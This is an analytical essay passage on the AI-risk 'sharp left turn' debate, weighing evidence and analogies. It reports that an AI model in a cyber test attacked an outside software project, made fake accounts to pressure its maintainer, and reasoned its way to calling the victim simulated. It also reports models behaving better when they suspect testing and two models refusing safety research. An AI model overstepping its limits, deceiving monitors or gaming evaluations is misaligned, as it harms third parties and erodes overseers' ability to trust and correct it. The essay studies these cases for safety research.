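Proponents have the opposite difficulty, because a list of incidents leaves out how many conversations people searched to find them. If a model does something appalling once in a million conversations, the chance of at least one case in ten million is over 99.9%. Every theory that allows for occasional failures predicts such a case, so its existence supports none of them. A measured rate is more useful, especially if both sides have predicted it beforehand.

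### The Mythos 5 incident

Researchers measured such rates after a serious incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the test's limits in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

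Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as simulated. To test how firmly it held to this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation with no internet access. The model continued its task from a summary of earlier work, into which they inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer or the internet was real. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

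This resembles what MIRI had said about understanding and motivation. Mythos 5 could give the right judgement when asked, but didn't act on it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have generalized less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they had too little information about the training to confirm this. Most of the other models they replayed showed a similar gap, although it was smaller or absent for several when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

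The model's reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated were also bad. It often cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project, but plenty of real programmers keep such files, so this wasn't evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues counted 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all favouring the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by the aim of completing the task. The model was in effect breaking the balance rule. Nothing here shows that it had a secret plan, but someone monitoring its reasoning for harmful intent could have missed the attack, because the model described it there as harmless.

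They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason in its reasoning for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
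| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is much less reassuring. A model that holds back mainly because it expects an attack to fail might attack once it becomes more capable, and the rates for OpenAI's three models rise with each generation.

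Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5. To an optimist, this is how developers make technology safe. They find a fault and train later versions not to have it. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that researchers were testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. A pessimist could conclude that Anthropic's models have learned when to behave well, and would do worse if they thought nobody was testing them. That would fit the false sense of security that Soares predicted.

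Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains it.

The published rates put some limits on the pessimist's reading. If suspecting a test always prevents an attack, and Mythos 5.1 is otherwise just like Mythos 5, then Mythos 5.1 must have suspected a test in about 99.5% of runs to bring the rate down from 60% to 0.3%. That is possible, since a model may suspect a test without writing it down, but it is a lot to assume. A mixture of better training and greater suspicion would explain the drop more easily.

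To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know what the newer models do when they don't suspect a test. They could vary the models' suspicion, for instance by making the same scenario look more or less realistic, while keeping the opportunity to attack the same. Merely comparing runs in which a model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't isn't enough, because a model may be more likely to become suspicious when it gets close to an attack. If the attack rate stayed near zero however realistic the scenario seemed, that would strongly support the optimist's reading, while a rise back towards 60% would strongly support the pessimist's.

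cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses the term "evaluation invariance" for how far a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. In Anthropic's own audits, the share of transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to affect a model's choices rose from 32% for Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2. But cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect. If 43% of transcripts are affected and the effect is large, a good score reveals much less than it seems to.

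Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may attack without expecting a real victim. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do in a real network. Optimists could dismiss bad results on these grounds, just as pessimists dismiss good results when a model suspects an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had said so about a real person, which shows that such statements are unreliable.

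### Critics and the same rule

The balance rule also applies to people who find good behaviour reassuring. Barnett and colleagues treat millions of everyday conversations as direct evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, but play down the six behaviours as human and rare. If good conversations are more probable when alignment is going well, bad ones must be less probable, so they are evidence that it is going badly. Because bad conversations are rare, each can be much stronger evidence than a good one, as in the example where one case of misbehaviour moved someone from 50% to 91% and one case of good behaviour moved them only to 48%. A critic can still conclude that the good cases outweigh the bad, but only after weighing both.

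Barnett and colleagues also discount the six behaviours for being too human, and the responses to jailbreaks, which do look alien, for having unusual causes. Each objection is reasonable by itself, but together the two make it hard to see what misbehaviour by a current model would count as evidence of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues criticise their opponents for much the same thing. To their credit, they don't dismiss every bad result. They consider flattery and reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating, to be among the most plausible sources of future risk because existing systems already do both.

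In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. Anyone who would have cited sabotage as support for the sharp left turn should become a little less confident in it. But two of the models often refused to help with safety research, which a pessimist could call obstruction and an optimist could call caution. Neither should claim much support from these refusals unless they said beforehand which they expected.

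Critics who call misbehaviour rare also have to explain the 60% rate for Mythos 5. They can correctly reply that AISI built the scenarios to tempt models, that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, and that Anthropic's later models did much better. But if such scenarios reveal little about everyday use, where a model has little to gain from misbehaving, then everyday use is an equally poor guide to how it would handle temptation.

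## Whether the choice of analogy assumes the conclusion

Tests of current models can't settle how a much more capable system would behave, so both sides also compare AI training with processes they understand better. Soares compares it with natural selection, Barnett and colleagues with raising a child, and others with breeding dogs. Each comparison favours the view of the person who chose it.

An argument by analogy infers that two things alike in some respects are alike in another. It begs the question if only someone who already expects the same outcome would agree that the two cases share whatever produces it. A councillor who merely compares a proposed bypass to the town's failed road schemes has this problem. But if the earlier schemes failed because they all emptied onto the same narrow bridge, and the bypass would too, the councillor has a good argument, and the bypass's supporters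 can check it on a map.

### The argument from evolution

Soares uses human evolution twice. Against people who expect AI to advance smoothly, he calls it the "one real example" of intelligence being developed, and in that example a single species left all the others far behind. His other use concerns goals. Natural selection favoured animals that passed on more copies of their genes, either directly or through relatives. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't have done either for the sake of their genes, since they couldn't reason about genes. Humans can, but they invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation. Written out in steps, the argument is:

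1. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for reproduction and nothing else.
2. When humans became able to understand reproduction and aim at it, they did not make it their goal.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in whatever respect caused this.
4. So when an AI becomes able to understand and aim at what its developers want, it will not make that its goal.

The conclusion depends on the third premise, that natural selection and AI training share the cause of the mismatch between what selection favoured and what humans want. Hardly anyone denies that the two processes are alike in some way, since both make many small changes and keep those that score well. But someone who expects alignment to carry over has no reason to accept that they share this cause.

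Suppose someone thinks trained goals are certain to fail if AI training shares this cause, and have a 30% chance of failing otherwise. If s is the probability that training shares the cause, then

P(goals fail to carry over) = s + (1 − s) × 0.3

Someone who puts s at 0.9 should be 93% confident of failure, and someone who puts it at 0.2 should be 44% confident, even if they agree on all the facts about apes and condoms.

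Soares gives a reason for the third premise that doesn't depend on evolution. He argues that training corrects false beliefs but not bad goals that happen to produce good behaviour. This saves the argument from begging the question, but the reason would be just as good without the evolutionary analogy, so the human case shows only that such a mismatch can happen. Soares also concedes in passing that people can foresee these difficulties and adjust their training, which gives them a better chance than natural selection had. That difference bears directly on the third premise, but he leaves discussing it for another time.

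Even the second premise is open to argument. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book cites sucralose, an almost calorie-free sweetener, as something nobody could have predicted from how evolution shaped our tastes. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that natural selection favoured reproduction, not calories. Where food is plentiful, sugar makes people obese and harms their fertility, so sucralose brings them closer to what selection favoured. Whether humans count as misaligned therefore depends partly on how we describe the original target.

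### Pope's objection

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks. Animals learn throughout their lives but pass on little besides their genes. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. Once humans could teach their children, some of the learning survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, knowledge would have built up about 100,000 times as fast as genes could change. The leap therefore doesn't require brains to have suddenly become much better.

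AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, not into millions of short-lived learners. They usually train each new model from scratch, but with far more computing power than the last. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about a ninth as much as the newest. Even if developers could reuse all of that computation, they would gain far less than humans gained from culture.

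Pope also denies that humans are an example of goals failing in a new environment. The brains of people alive today learned from modern life from the start, not from life on the savannah, so he regards ancient and modern humans as separate training runs on different data. This is a good point about people who grow up with ice cream, but it works less well for contraception, because many women who grew up before the pill existed began taking it as adults.

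To illustrate his case, Pope imagines engineers who hear that a rival firm's cars sometimes explode. They investigate and find that insane space clowns run the firm and use landmines as hubcaps, so other carmakers can learn nothing from the explosions. The story begs the question if anyone treats it as an argument, because Pope gave the explosions a cause that no sane engineer would copy. If he had chosen a leaking fuel tank, the explosions would have been a useful warning. His case depends instead on the calculation about lost learning, which readers can check.

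In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes replies that humans also select good ideas and build on them, as well as passing them on. He expects another 100,000 years of this to change the world even more than the last 100,000 did, so the leap can't be just a one-off effect of culture getting started. That is a fair reply about how far a learner might go, but it doesn't restore evolution as evidence for a sudden jump in AI, and Byrnes doesn't try to do so. He agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions.

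### Children and dogs

Barnett and colleagues think that AI training is more like learning in a human brain than like natural selection. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network directly. They give the example of a child who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest. The child will very probably come to think so too, and they conclude, "You do get what you train for."

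The difference between genes and connections weakens Soares's third premise. But the upbringing example is as selective as the condom example. In a society where everyone condemns adultery, children also learn that adultery is wrong, and some later commit it. The example shows that upbringing can instil an opinion, while the dispute is about what a system will do when it has new powers and something to gain. Children also have inborn feelings that their parents did not have to create. To reach their conclusion, Barnett and colleagues need a premise like Soares's third, that AI training resembles upbringing in whatever way makes upbringing work.

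Carlsmith, whose essay on human-like motivations reviews the book's central argument, identifies a more specific difference from evolution. Natural selection couldn't have given early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of it, whereas AI systems learn early in training what honesty and helpfulness are. He accepts that a system can understand honesty without caring about it, but thinks that having the concept early makes it more likely to shape what the system wants. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, still finds it plausible that AI motives will be strange, and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such systems once they are smarter than people.

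Pope makes a related point in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Natural selection couldn't penalize a taste for ice cream because there was none in the ancestral environment, whereas developers can penalize an AI for doing things they don't want. But they can penalize only what they notice, and Soares is worried about opportunities that don't exist during training, just as ice cream didn't exist in the ancestral environment.

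In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano prefers animal breeding to natural selection as an analogy because breeders, like AI developers, deliberately choose what to encourage. He thinks that if people were bred to be friendly and accept correction, they would quite likely stay that way across the range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the programme carefully, he expects it might break down only very far beyond current human abilities. He calls this a "much more tentative conclusion" than the one Yudkowsky draws from evolution.

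*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* develops its analogy using dogs. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of a stress hormone than wolves, and they release a hormone linked to bonding in response to human faces. The breeds that attack people unprompted are mostly those that people bred for aggression. The post argues that gradient descent should do better than breeding because it doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation. But it also says that a superintelligent dog might still be a disaster, because the dog might love its owners and still replace humanity with better owners.

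Dog breeding can also be used to argue for pessimism. One MIRI employee, giving a personal view, pointed out that people bred bulldogs and pugs for their looks and got animals that struggle to breathe. Selection changed something the breeders weren't watching. Another reader objected that breeders have never had to find out how a dog would behave if it ruled the galaxy.

### A designer instead of evolution

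Byrnes keeps the human example but imagines that a minor goddess called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them brains that learn throughout life, and inborn drives such as pain and a liking for sweet food. After testing and adjusting the design in Africa, she leaves them alone and comes back in 2025.

Much of what Ev finds surprises her. People care about tattoos and the position of Jupiter, and they take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. She gave them a drive to explore so that they would learn about their surroundings, but it keeps some of them indoors playing video games. In this version of the analogy, Ev stands for the programmers, learning within a lifetime stands for AI training, and the 100,000 years stand for a period when AI systems work things out without detailed human approval.

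Byrnes's comparison is better than Soares's. It avoids the objection that genes are too coarse a target, because Ev designs the drives and each brain then does its own learning. It also makes the disputed assumption clear. Ev didn't supervise anyone for 100,000 years, and Byrnes admits that closer supervision would be a big difference. He has separate reasons for doubting that people will supervise AI that closely.

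The story can't show that Ev failed, however. Some writers think she should be fairly pleased, because humans still have children and may one day settle other planets. Byrnes replies that she is fictional, so readers can give her whatever goal they like. He claims only that she would be surprised, and that programmers might be too. This is a much weaker claim than misalignment, since parents are often surprised by children who turn out well.

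| Process | Someone chooses what to reward | It directly shapes what the learner learns | The learner gains vast new options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection of humans | No | No | Yes |
| Dog breeding | Yes | No | No |
| Human upbringing | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Ev's design | Yes | Yes, through inborn drives | Yes |
| AI training | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Soares is right |

The critics' comparisons with dogs and children fit AI better in the first two respects, which concern how training works, while Soares's comparison with evolution fits better in the last, which concerns what happens afterwards. Someone who thinks the method of training decides the outcome will therefore find the critics' comparisons convincing, and someone who thinks new options decide it will prefer Soares's. Ev matches AI in all three respects, but only because Byrnes invented her to.

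One reader defended the book against much of this criticism by arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution only to show that the link between training and preferences is complicated. On this reading, their pessimism depends on further claims, such as that some complications appear only after an AI has reflected on itself or built other AIs. If so, the analogy doesn't have to prove much, but those further claims need their own evidence. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that evidence is missing, and calls the claim that AI will be seriously misaligned however people train it "barely justified".

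### Smooth progress as a default

Yudkowsky accuses his opponents of the same thing. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, he went through Christiano's essay on takeoff, which has to explain why a small difference between chimpanzee and human brains had such an enormous effect. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, and that a process can improve steadily at what it selects for while other things change abruptly. He expects AI's usefulness to rise smoothly because developers will aim at it directly.

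This is the reasoning Yudkowsky had in mind when he accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance. Finding a reason why the human case might not apply doesn't show that AI will progress smoothly, unless smooth progress was already the default. He imagines a mirror-image essay that assumes a fast takeoff and then points out possible flaws in every argument for a slow one. Christiano's argument can be written in the same form as Soares's:

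1. When many people work hard to make a technology more useful, it usually improves in small steps.
2. AI resembles those technologies in whatever respect makes their progress smooth.
3. So AI will become more useful in small steps.

The conclusion here depends on the second premise, which someone who thinks intelligence has a threshold will reject. Yudkowsky's example of a threshold is a nuclear pile. If each neutron released leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 rounds. If the average is 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold. This shows that small improvements in a design don't guarantee small improvements in results. But Yudkowsky chose the pile because it has a threshold, so it isn't evidence that AI has one.

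Like Soares, Christiano has some independent support for his disputed premise. He thinks that when many well-funded teams compete, they use up the easy gains and leave few large ones to find suddenly. He attributes AlphaGo's leap to a large laboratory entering a field where progress had depended mainly on individual programmers. This can be tested, since jumps should be rarer in crowded fields than in neglected ones. But competition ensures only that people look hard for improvements. If one small addition to a design made it far more general, competitors would find the addition sooner, but the gain would still be sudden.

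Christiano also puts a limit on how much anyone can learn from the human leap. Suppose that if intelligence has a threshold, a leap like ours was certain. If it has none, the leap could still have happened because evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness. Let p be the probability that this second explanation is right, given that there is no threshold. Then

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / p

Someone who puts p at 0.5 can at most double the odds of a threshold, while someone who puts it at 0.05 can multiply them by up to 20. Yudkowsky replies that theories which explain away the few awkward cases often don't deserve a high prior probability. That is true of theories people invent for that purpose, but biologists would have accepted that evolution does not select for usefulness itself before anyone debated AI. It remains unclear how much of the leap this explains.

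By the same standard, both accusations are partly right. Each side relies on a resemblance that the other has reason to doubt, and its argument for that resemblance falls well short of proof. Christiano has many examples of smooth progress, but few involve anything like general intelligence, and Yudkowsky has only one example that does. Pope is also open to Yudkowsky's complaint when he asks why, without the evolution analogy, anyone should consider a sudden burst of generality that defeats alignment. Refuting one argument for a forecast returns the forecast to the probability it had before that argument, which may not be low.

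### The hard problem and the free parameter

Soares had already heard objections like these, and his 2022 post lists three that sceptics usually make to the human example: natural selection wasn't a very intelligent optimizer, humans may not have been so far above the trend, and the decisive advantage may have been culture. Christiano had made an argument close to the first in his essay on takeoff, and Pope later developed the third. Soares doesn't answer the three objections, and says instead that failing to believe in the hard problem is a "surefire way to avoid tackling it".

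The remark is true if the problem exists, but if it doesn't, believing in it will waste years of work. Anyone can make the same remark about any alleged danger, including the undetectable crack in the third gear. It could start a different argument, that researchers should study the problem in case it is real, because ignoring a real problem would be much worse than studying an imaginary one. In a footnote, Soares rejects the extreme version of that argument, that people should work on AI risk even if its probability is tiny, because the stakes are high. He thinks the probability is large, which needs separate support. The remark doesn't beg the question in the strict sense, since he offers it in place of further argument.

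Soares's claim that goals are a "free parameter" matters more. He thinks that many kinds of training draw a system towards good reasoning, but that the goal it reasons towards can vary freely. Critics might object that this assumes goals and abilities can vary independently, which is the point in dispute.

Whether the analogy assumes the conclusion depends on what "free" means. It might mean only that a capable system could have almost any goal, which most of Soares's critics could accept. Barnett and colleagues, for example, grant that friendly chatbots could logically have alien motives, but object that nothing shows they do. "Free" might also mean that the training that makes a system capable doesn't determine its goals. Height and shoe size are free only in the first sense, since a tall person can have small feet but the two usually grow together. If Soares needs the second sense and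 supports it only with the first, he has assumed his conclusion.

Even in the second sense, a free parameter doesn't have to drift. A thermostat works equally well at any setting, and fitting a more powerful boiler doesn't change the setting. To show that alignment will fail, Soares needs to show that developers will set the parameter wrongly or that something will later move it. He argues for both, on the grounds that training can't distinguish the intended goal from others that produce the same behaviour, and that a capable system has reasons to resist restrictions such as shutdown. These arguments could be wrong, but they don't presuppose the conclusion, and the term "free parameter" adds little to them.

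Optimists argue that an AI's goals can even cover things it isn't yet able to do. Byrnes illustrates this with his own case: he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. People can judge many outcomes that nobody knows how to bring about, so an AI that learned their preferences might apply them to things it couldn't yet do. This argument makes it harder to treat goals as just what is left over once training has produced ability. But it assumes that the AI cares about those preferences and will keep caring as its ideas change, and pessimists doubt both.

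### What a fair analogy would need

People should choose an analogy before they know which side it favours, but everyone in this dispute already knew that humans use condoms and that most dogs are friendly. Researchers could reduce the problem by first agreeing on which features of AI training matter, and then collecting every process that has them, including the inconvenient ones. Soares rules most of these out in advance with the phrase "one real example". The commenter who compared his argument to turning energy into matter also asked whether raising a child counts as an example of developing intelligence, which would mean there are billions of examples.

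The cases must also match in the feature that is supposed to cause the result. The same commenter observed that any solution to alignment will use some difference between evolution and AI development. The human example therefore can't show whether the difference a proposal uses is important or trivial. Listing similarities doesn't help much either. *The Selfish Machine* discusses another lesson people draw from evolution, that aliens would probably be selfish and power-hungry because ruthless competition had shaped them. Optimists reply that the comparison with AI fails on this point. They could be right even if Soares is right about goals, because the two arguments depend on different features of natural selection.

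Finally, an analogy should face a test it could fail. One reader asked whether comparing AI with evolution had ever predicted anything about neural networks except doom. Another listed several examples, including that a species well adapted to one habitat often does badly elsewhere, much as networks can fit their training examples too closely. The first reader replied that such matches are easy to find afterwards, and that brains, by contrast, had helped researchers design networks.

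Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a suggestion that is easier to test, which is that an AI's preferences might be chaotic enough to differ if developers trained it twice. Developers can check this by training a present-day model repeatedly, changing only the random starting point, and comparing how the resulting models behave in unfamiliar situations. If the preferences kept coming out the same, that would count against this part of the comparison with evolution, though they could still be wrong every time.

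The comparison with upbringing fits one experimental finding poorly. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that people's values don't usually change so much after a few recent rewards. The breeding analogy might have made the finding less surprising, because breeding for one trait can have unintended effects on others, as it did in pugs, although nobody seems to have made that prediction beforehand. The post concedes that no analogy can replace studying gradient descent itself.

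Pope had already proposed a way to do that. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, which make 88 pairs, and suggested picking a pair at random to see whether the advance weakens the technique. He expected some interference that ordinary engineering could fix, and worse trouble for methods that depend on a network's internal structure. All eleven advances were modest steps made by human researchers, so good results would be weak evidence about a system that made a much larger leap on its own. But if even modest steps regularly broke the techniques, Pope would have to give up his forecast, regardless of anyone's view of the evolution analogy.

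## Arguments that rest on withheld or inarticulate reasons

Some of the confidence in the sharp left turn may come from reasons that outsiders can't examine. A person might keep a reason private because they think publishing it would help somebody build dangerous AI, or they might have an intuition, formed over years of work, that they can't put into words. Critics object that the most confident parts of the case may depend on these uncheckable reasons.

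Someone who withholds their reasons can still show them to a trusted outsider, who can report whether they hold up. An intuition that a person can't put into words can't be checked this way, so others can judge only how reliable that person tends to be.

### MIRI's private research

In November 2018, Soares announced in *2018 update* that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. The research aimed at what he called deconfusion, or becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, at ten he was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, but the confusion was gone by the time he was twenty because he had learned concepts that mathematicians had developed since 1700.

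Soares worried that some of MIRI's work might be an infohazard, knowledge that does harm by spreading. He didn't know whether its insights would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower bound for every number in a calculation, is harmless in this sense because it makes results more trustworthy but no faster, so it wouldn't speed up anybody's AI. Probability theory can't pick out the cats in a set of photographs, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares thought this uncertainty called for delay, possibly a very long one.

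He also had more ordinary reasons. Researchers had been avoiding some ideas because they worried about where those ideas might lead, and they reported thinking more freely in private. Writing for outsiders took time, and few outsiders seemed to want half-formed thoughts. Nothing in the announcement suggests that MIRI was withholding a proof of disaster. Soares called most of the current research a form of rambling, and said that if pressed on what he meant by "optimization" and "aiming", he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense. He was already worried that AI training, like evolution, would produce goals that differ from the ones it selects for, but he admitted that he was still confused about much of the question, so at least some of the gaps in the public argument were things he had not worked out himself.

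MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that the policy covered the institute's research overall but allowed exceptions. When Hubinger joined, he said his own work would stay public by default.

Defenders can point out that other fields also keep dangerous knowledge secret. Weapons laboratories don't publish their designs, and people who find a serious flaw in widely used software often tell its maintainers first. But people in these fields can often prove that they know something without revealing it, just as a locksmith can prove he can open a safe by opening it behind a curtain. MIRI had no such demonstration. Soares wrote that, for the moment, outsiders would have to recognize its progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from what the new understanding let people do.

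He openly said that he expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less feedback from researchers elsewhere, and donors would find it harder to know whether its work was worth supporting. Readers have the same difficulty in deciding how much to believe. The loss of feedback also makes the private reasons less reliable, because an error can survive for years if everyone who sees the argument shares the assumption behind the error.

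### A dilemma about speaking

The clearest case of Yudkowsky citing danger as a reason to withhold an argument comes from the 2021 dialogues. Soares thought Ngo was asking Yudkowsky to clarify or drop his claim that facts about how much computing power AI needs should move Ngo's views in a predictable direction. Yudkowsky said that anyone who states a correct theory of how AGI gets its capabilities does "a disservice to Earth", while an argument that relies on an incorrect theory isn't sound. He thought a more abstract argument might avoid this problem, but said he didn't know how to make one for exactly what Ngo cared about.

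If the dilemma covered every theory about AGI capabilities, nobody could responsibly publish a sound argument based on one. But Yudkowsky published one the following year, when he argued in *AGI ruin* that a relatively simple core structure explains why general intelligence works. So he must think some true theories are safe to state. That seems right, since telling people that a bomb could destroy a city doesn't teach them to enrich uranium.

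The dilemma is most convincing when a forecast depends on knowing how to build AGI. Someone who believes that AGI needs far less computing power than people suppose, and knows why, would help its builders by explaining. The dilemma is a less convincing reason to withhold an account of why alignment would fail, since knowing how a system's goals go wrong would usually do less to make the system more capable. Soares's comparison with probability theory is a reason not to be certain of this. Still, danger is a better excuse for gaps in the argument about capabilities than for gaps in the argument about alignment, which readers have complained about most.

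None of the 43 items in *AGI ruin* withholds detail on the ground that it would be dangerous, but Yudkowsky does withhold something for political reasons. He thinks somebody will have to use AI for a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it because every real option he knows of is outside the range of ideas the public will discuss. The omission concerns what people should do with an aligned AI rather than whether an AI would stay aligned.

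Other explanations are missing for lack of time. In a comment that Shah and Yudkowsky reprinted, Yudkowsky says that explaining how people come to trust different kinds of theory would take a series of essays he doesn't have time to write.

### Understanding that has to be earned

Yudkowsky describes his ability to notice lethal problems without prompting as an "opaque piece of cognitive machinery" that he doesn't know how to train into anyone else. He writes that reading his list and agreeing with it doesn't make someone his peer, because a peer would have to be able to write it from scratch.

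He had made a similar argument after the debate in which he recommended working through dozens of puzzles about rational choice, saying that most people assume his talk of consequentialism is empty because they have never used a really deep generalization. One sympathetic reader apologized for having no quick way to show others the pattern that powerful theories share and suggested classes in physics and economics, followed by exercises.

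This advice may be good, since plenty of mathematics makes no sense until a student has done the problems. But the student can then produce a proof that a stranger can check. Someone who finished Yudkowsky's exercises and still disagreed with him might just be told that they needed more practice. Ngo, who complained that the abstraction existed only in Yudkowsky's head, was not a beginner. The advice would be easier to test if its supporters said beforehand how much practice is enough and what a person should be able to do afterwards.

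Soares cites Michael Faraday to show that people can be right before they can explain why. Faraday discovered many of the phenomena of electromagnetism in the nineteenth century, but he couldn't formalize the intuition that guided him, and could pass it on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read the work and expressed it in a few equations. The example does show that inarticulate judgement can be excellent, but Faraday was experimenting with real magnets and wires, which could quickly expose a wrong guess. People also remember him because he turned out to be right, and have mostly forgotten the investigators whose strong intuitions came to nothing, so we can't infer from his case how often such judgement is this good.

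### The argument without its unpublished reasons

Proponents can reply that none of this matters, because the published argument is meant to stand alone. Some evidence supports this. Soares moderated the first dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, and the editors of the transcripts say that the transcripts are complete and that almost nothing of substance was cut. When *AGI ruin* appeared, Hubinger answered its complaint that nobody else had written such a list by quoting earlier work that made some of the same points. Vaniver agreed that the list contained little unpublished material.

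A reader can test the reply by ignoring every unpublished reason and asking which steps still have support.

| Step | Published support | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do far more than its training covered | The same reasoning works in many fields, as it did for humans | How suddenly this will happen |
| Training won't single out the intended goal | Different goals can produce the same behaviour in training | Little |
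| The goal it does produce will be a bad one | The human case, and the claim that alignment has no simple core | Why bad goals are so much more likely than good ones |
| Training to accept shutdown will break | Staying switched on helps with almost any goal | How strongly this would act on a trained network |
| Nobody will repair the fault in time | A fatal first try allows no second one | How much people can learn beforehand |

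The missing reasons weaken the third step most. Yudkowsky writes that there are "deep theoretical reasons" to expect AI training to repeat what happened with humans, but he doesn't spell them out in that item. A little later he says that good reasoning has a simple core and that alignment doesn't. His point that training doesn't correct a bad goal that passes every test explains why training might produce one. But to conclude that it almost certainly will, we need to know why there is no simple core of alignment for training to find, and Yudkowsky mostly just asserts that there isn't.

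The fourth step has further support that is hard to weigh. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without actively trying to get shut down. Suppose that if such a formula exists, a search like MIRI's would have found it with probability q. The failure then favours the view that there is no formula by a likelihood ratio of

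1 / (1 − q)

The failure is strong evidence if q is 0.9, which makes the ratio 10, but almost no evidence if q is 0.1, which makes the ratio about 1.1. A reader can estimate q only by knowing what MIRI tried, so any attempts that MIRI kept private can add very little to the public case.

Without the unpublished reasons, the sharp left turn is still a serious possibility with a definite argument behind it, but near-certainty about it is no longer justified.

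It is also hard to tell how much of Yudkowsky's confidence comes from the published arguments. When Shah drafted a summary of the debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky asked people to stop calling things his "main argument" unless he had called them that himself, because he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions. Shah then asked whether the argument was one of several independent ones, so that refuting it would barely change Yudkowsky's overall view, or the main one in an unusual form. If someone refutes a published argument and Yudkowsky stays just as confident, critics can't tell whether he has other good arguments or is relying on something nobody else can see.

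### Garfinkel on deferring to Yudkowsky

A judgement can be evidence even if nobody can inspect the reasons for it, just as a smoke alarm is evidence of fire to people who don't know how it works. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the alarm goes off when there is no fire. Suppose someone thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and an expert then warns that it is. If the expert would give this warning 90% of the time when such a danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises only to about 14%. If the expert would give it only 10% of the time when the danger isn't real, the probability rises to 50%.

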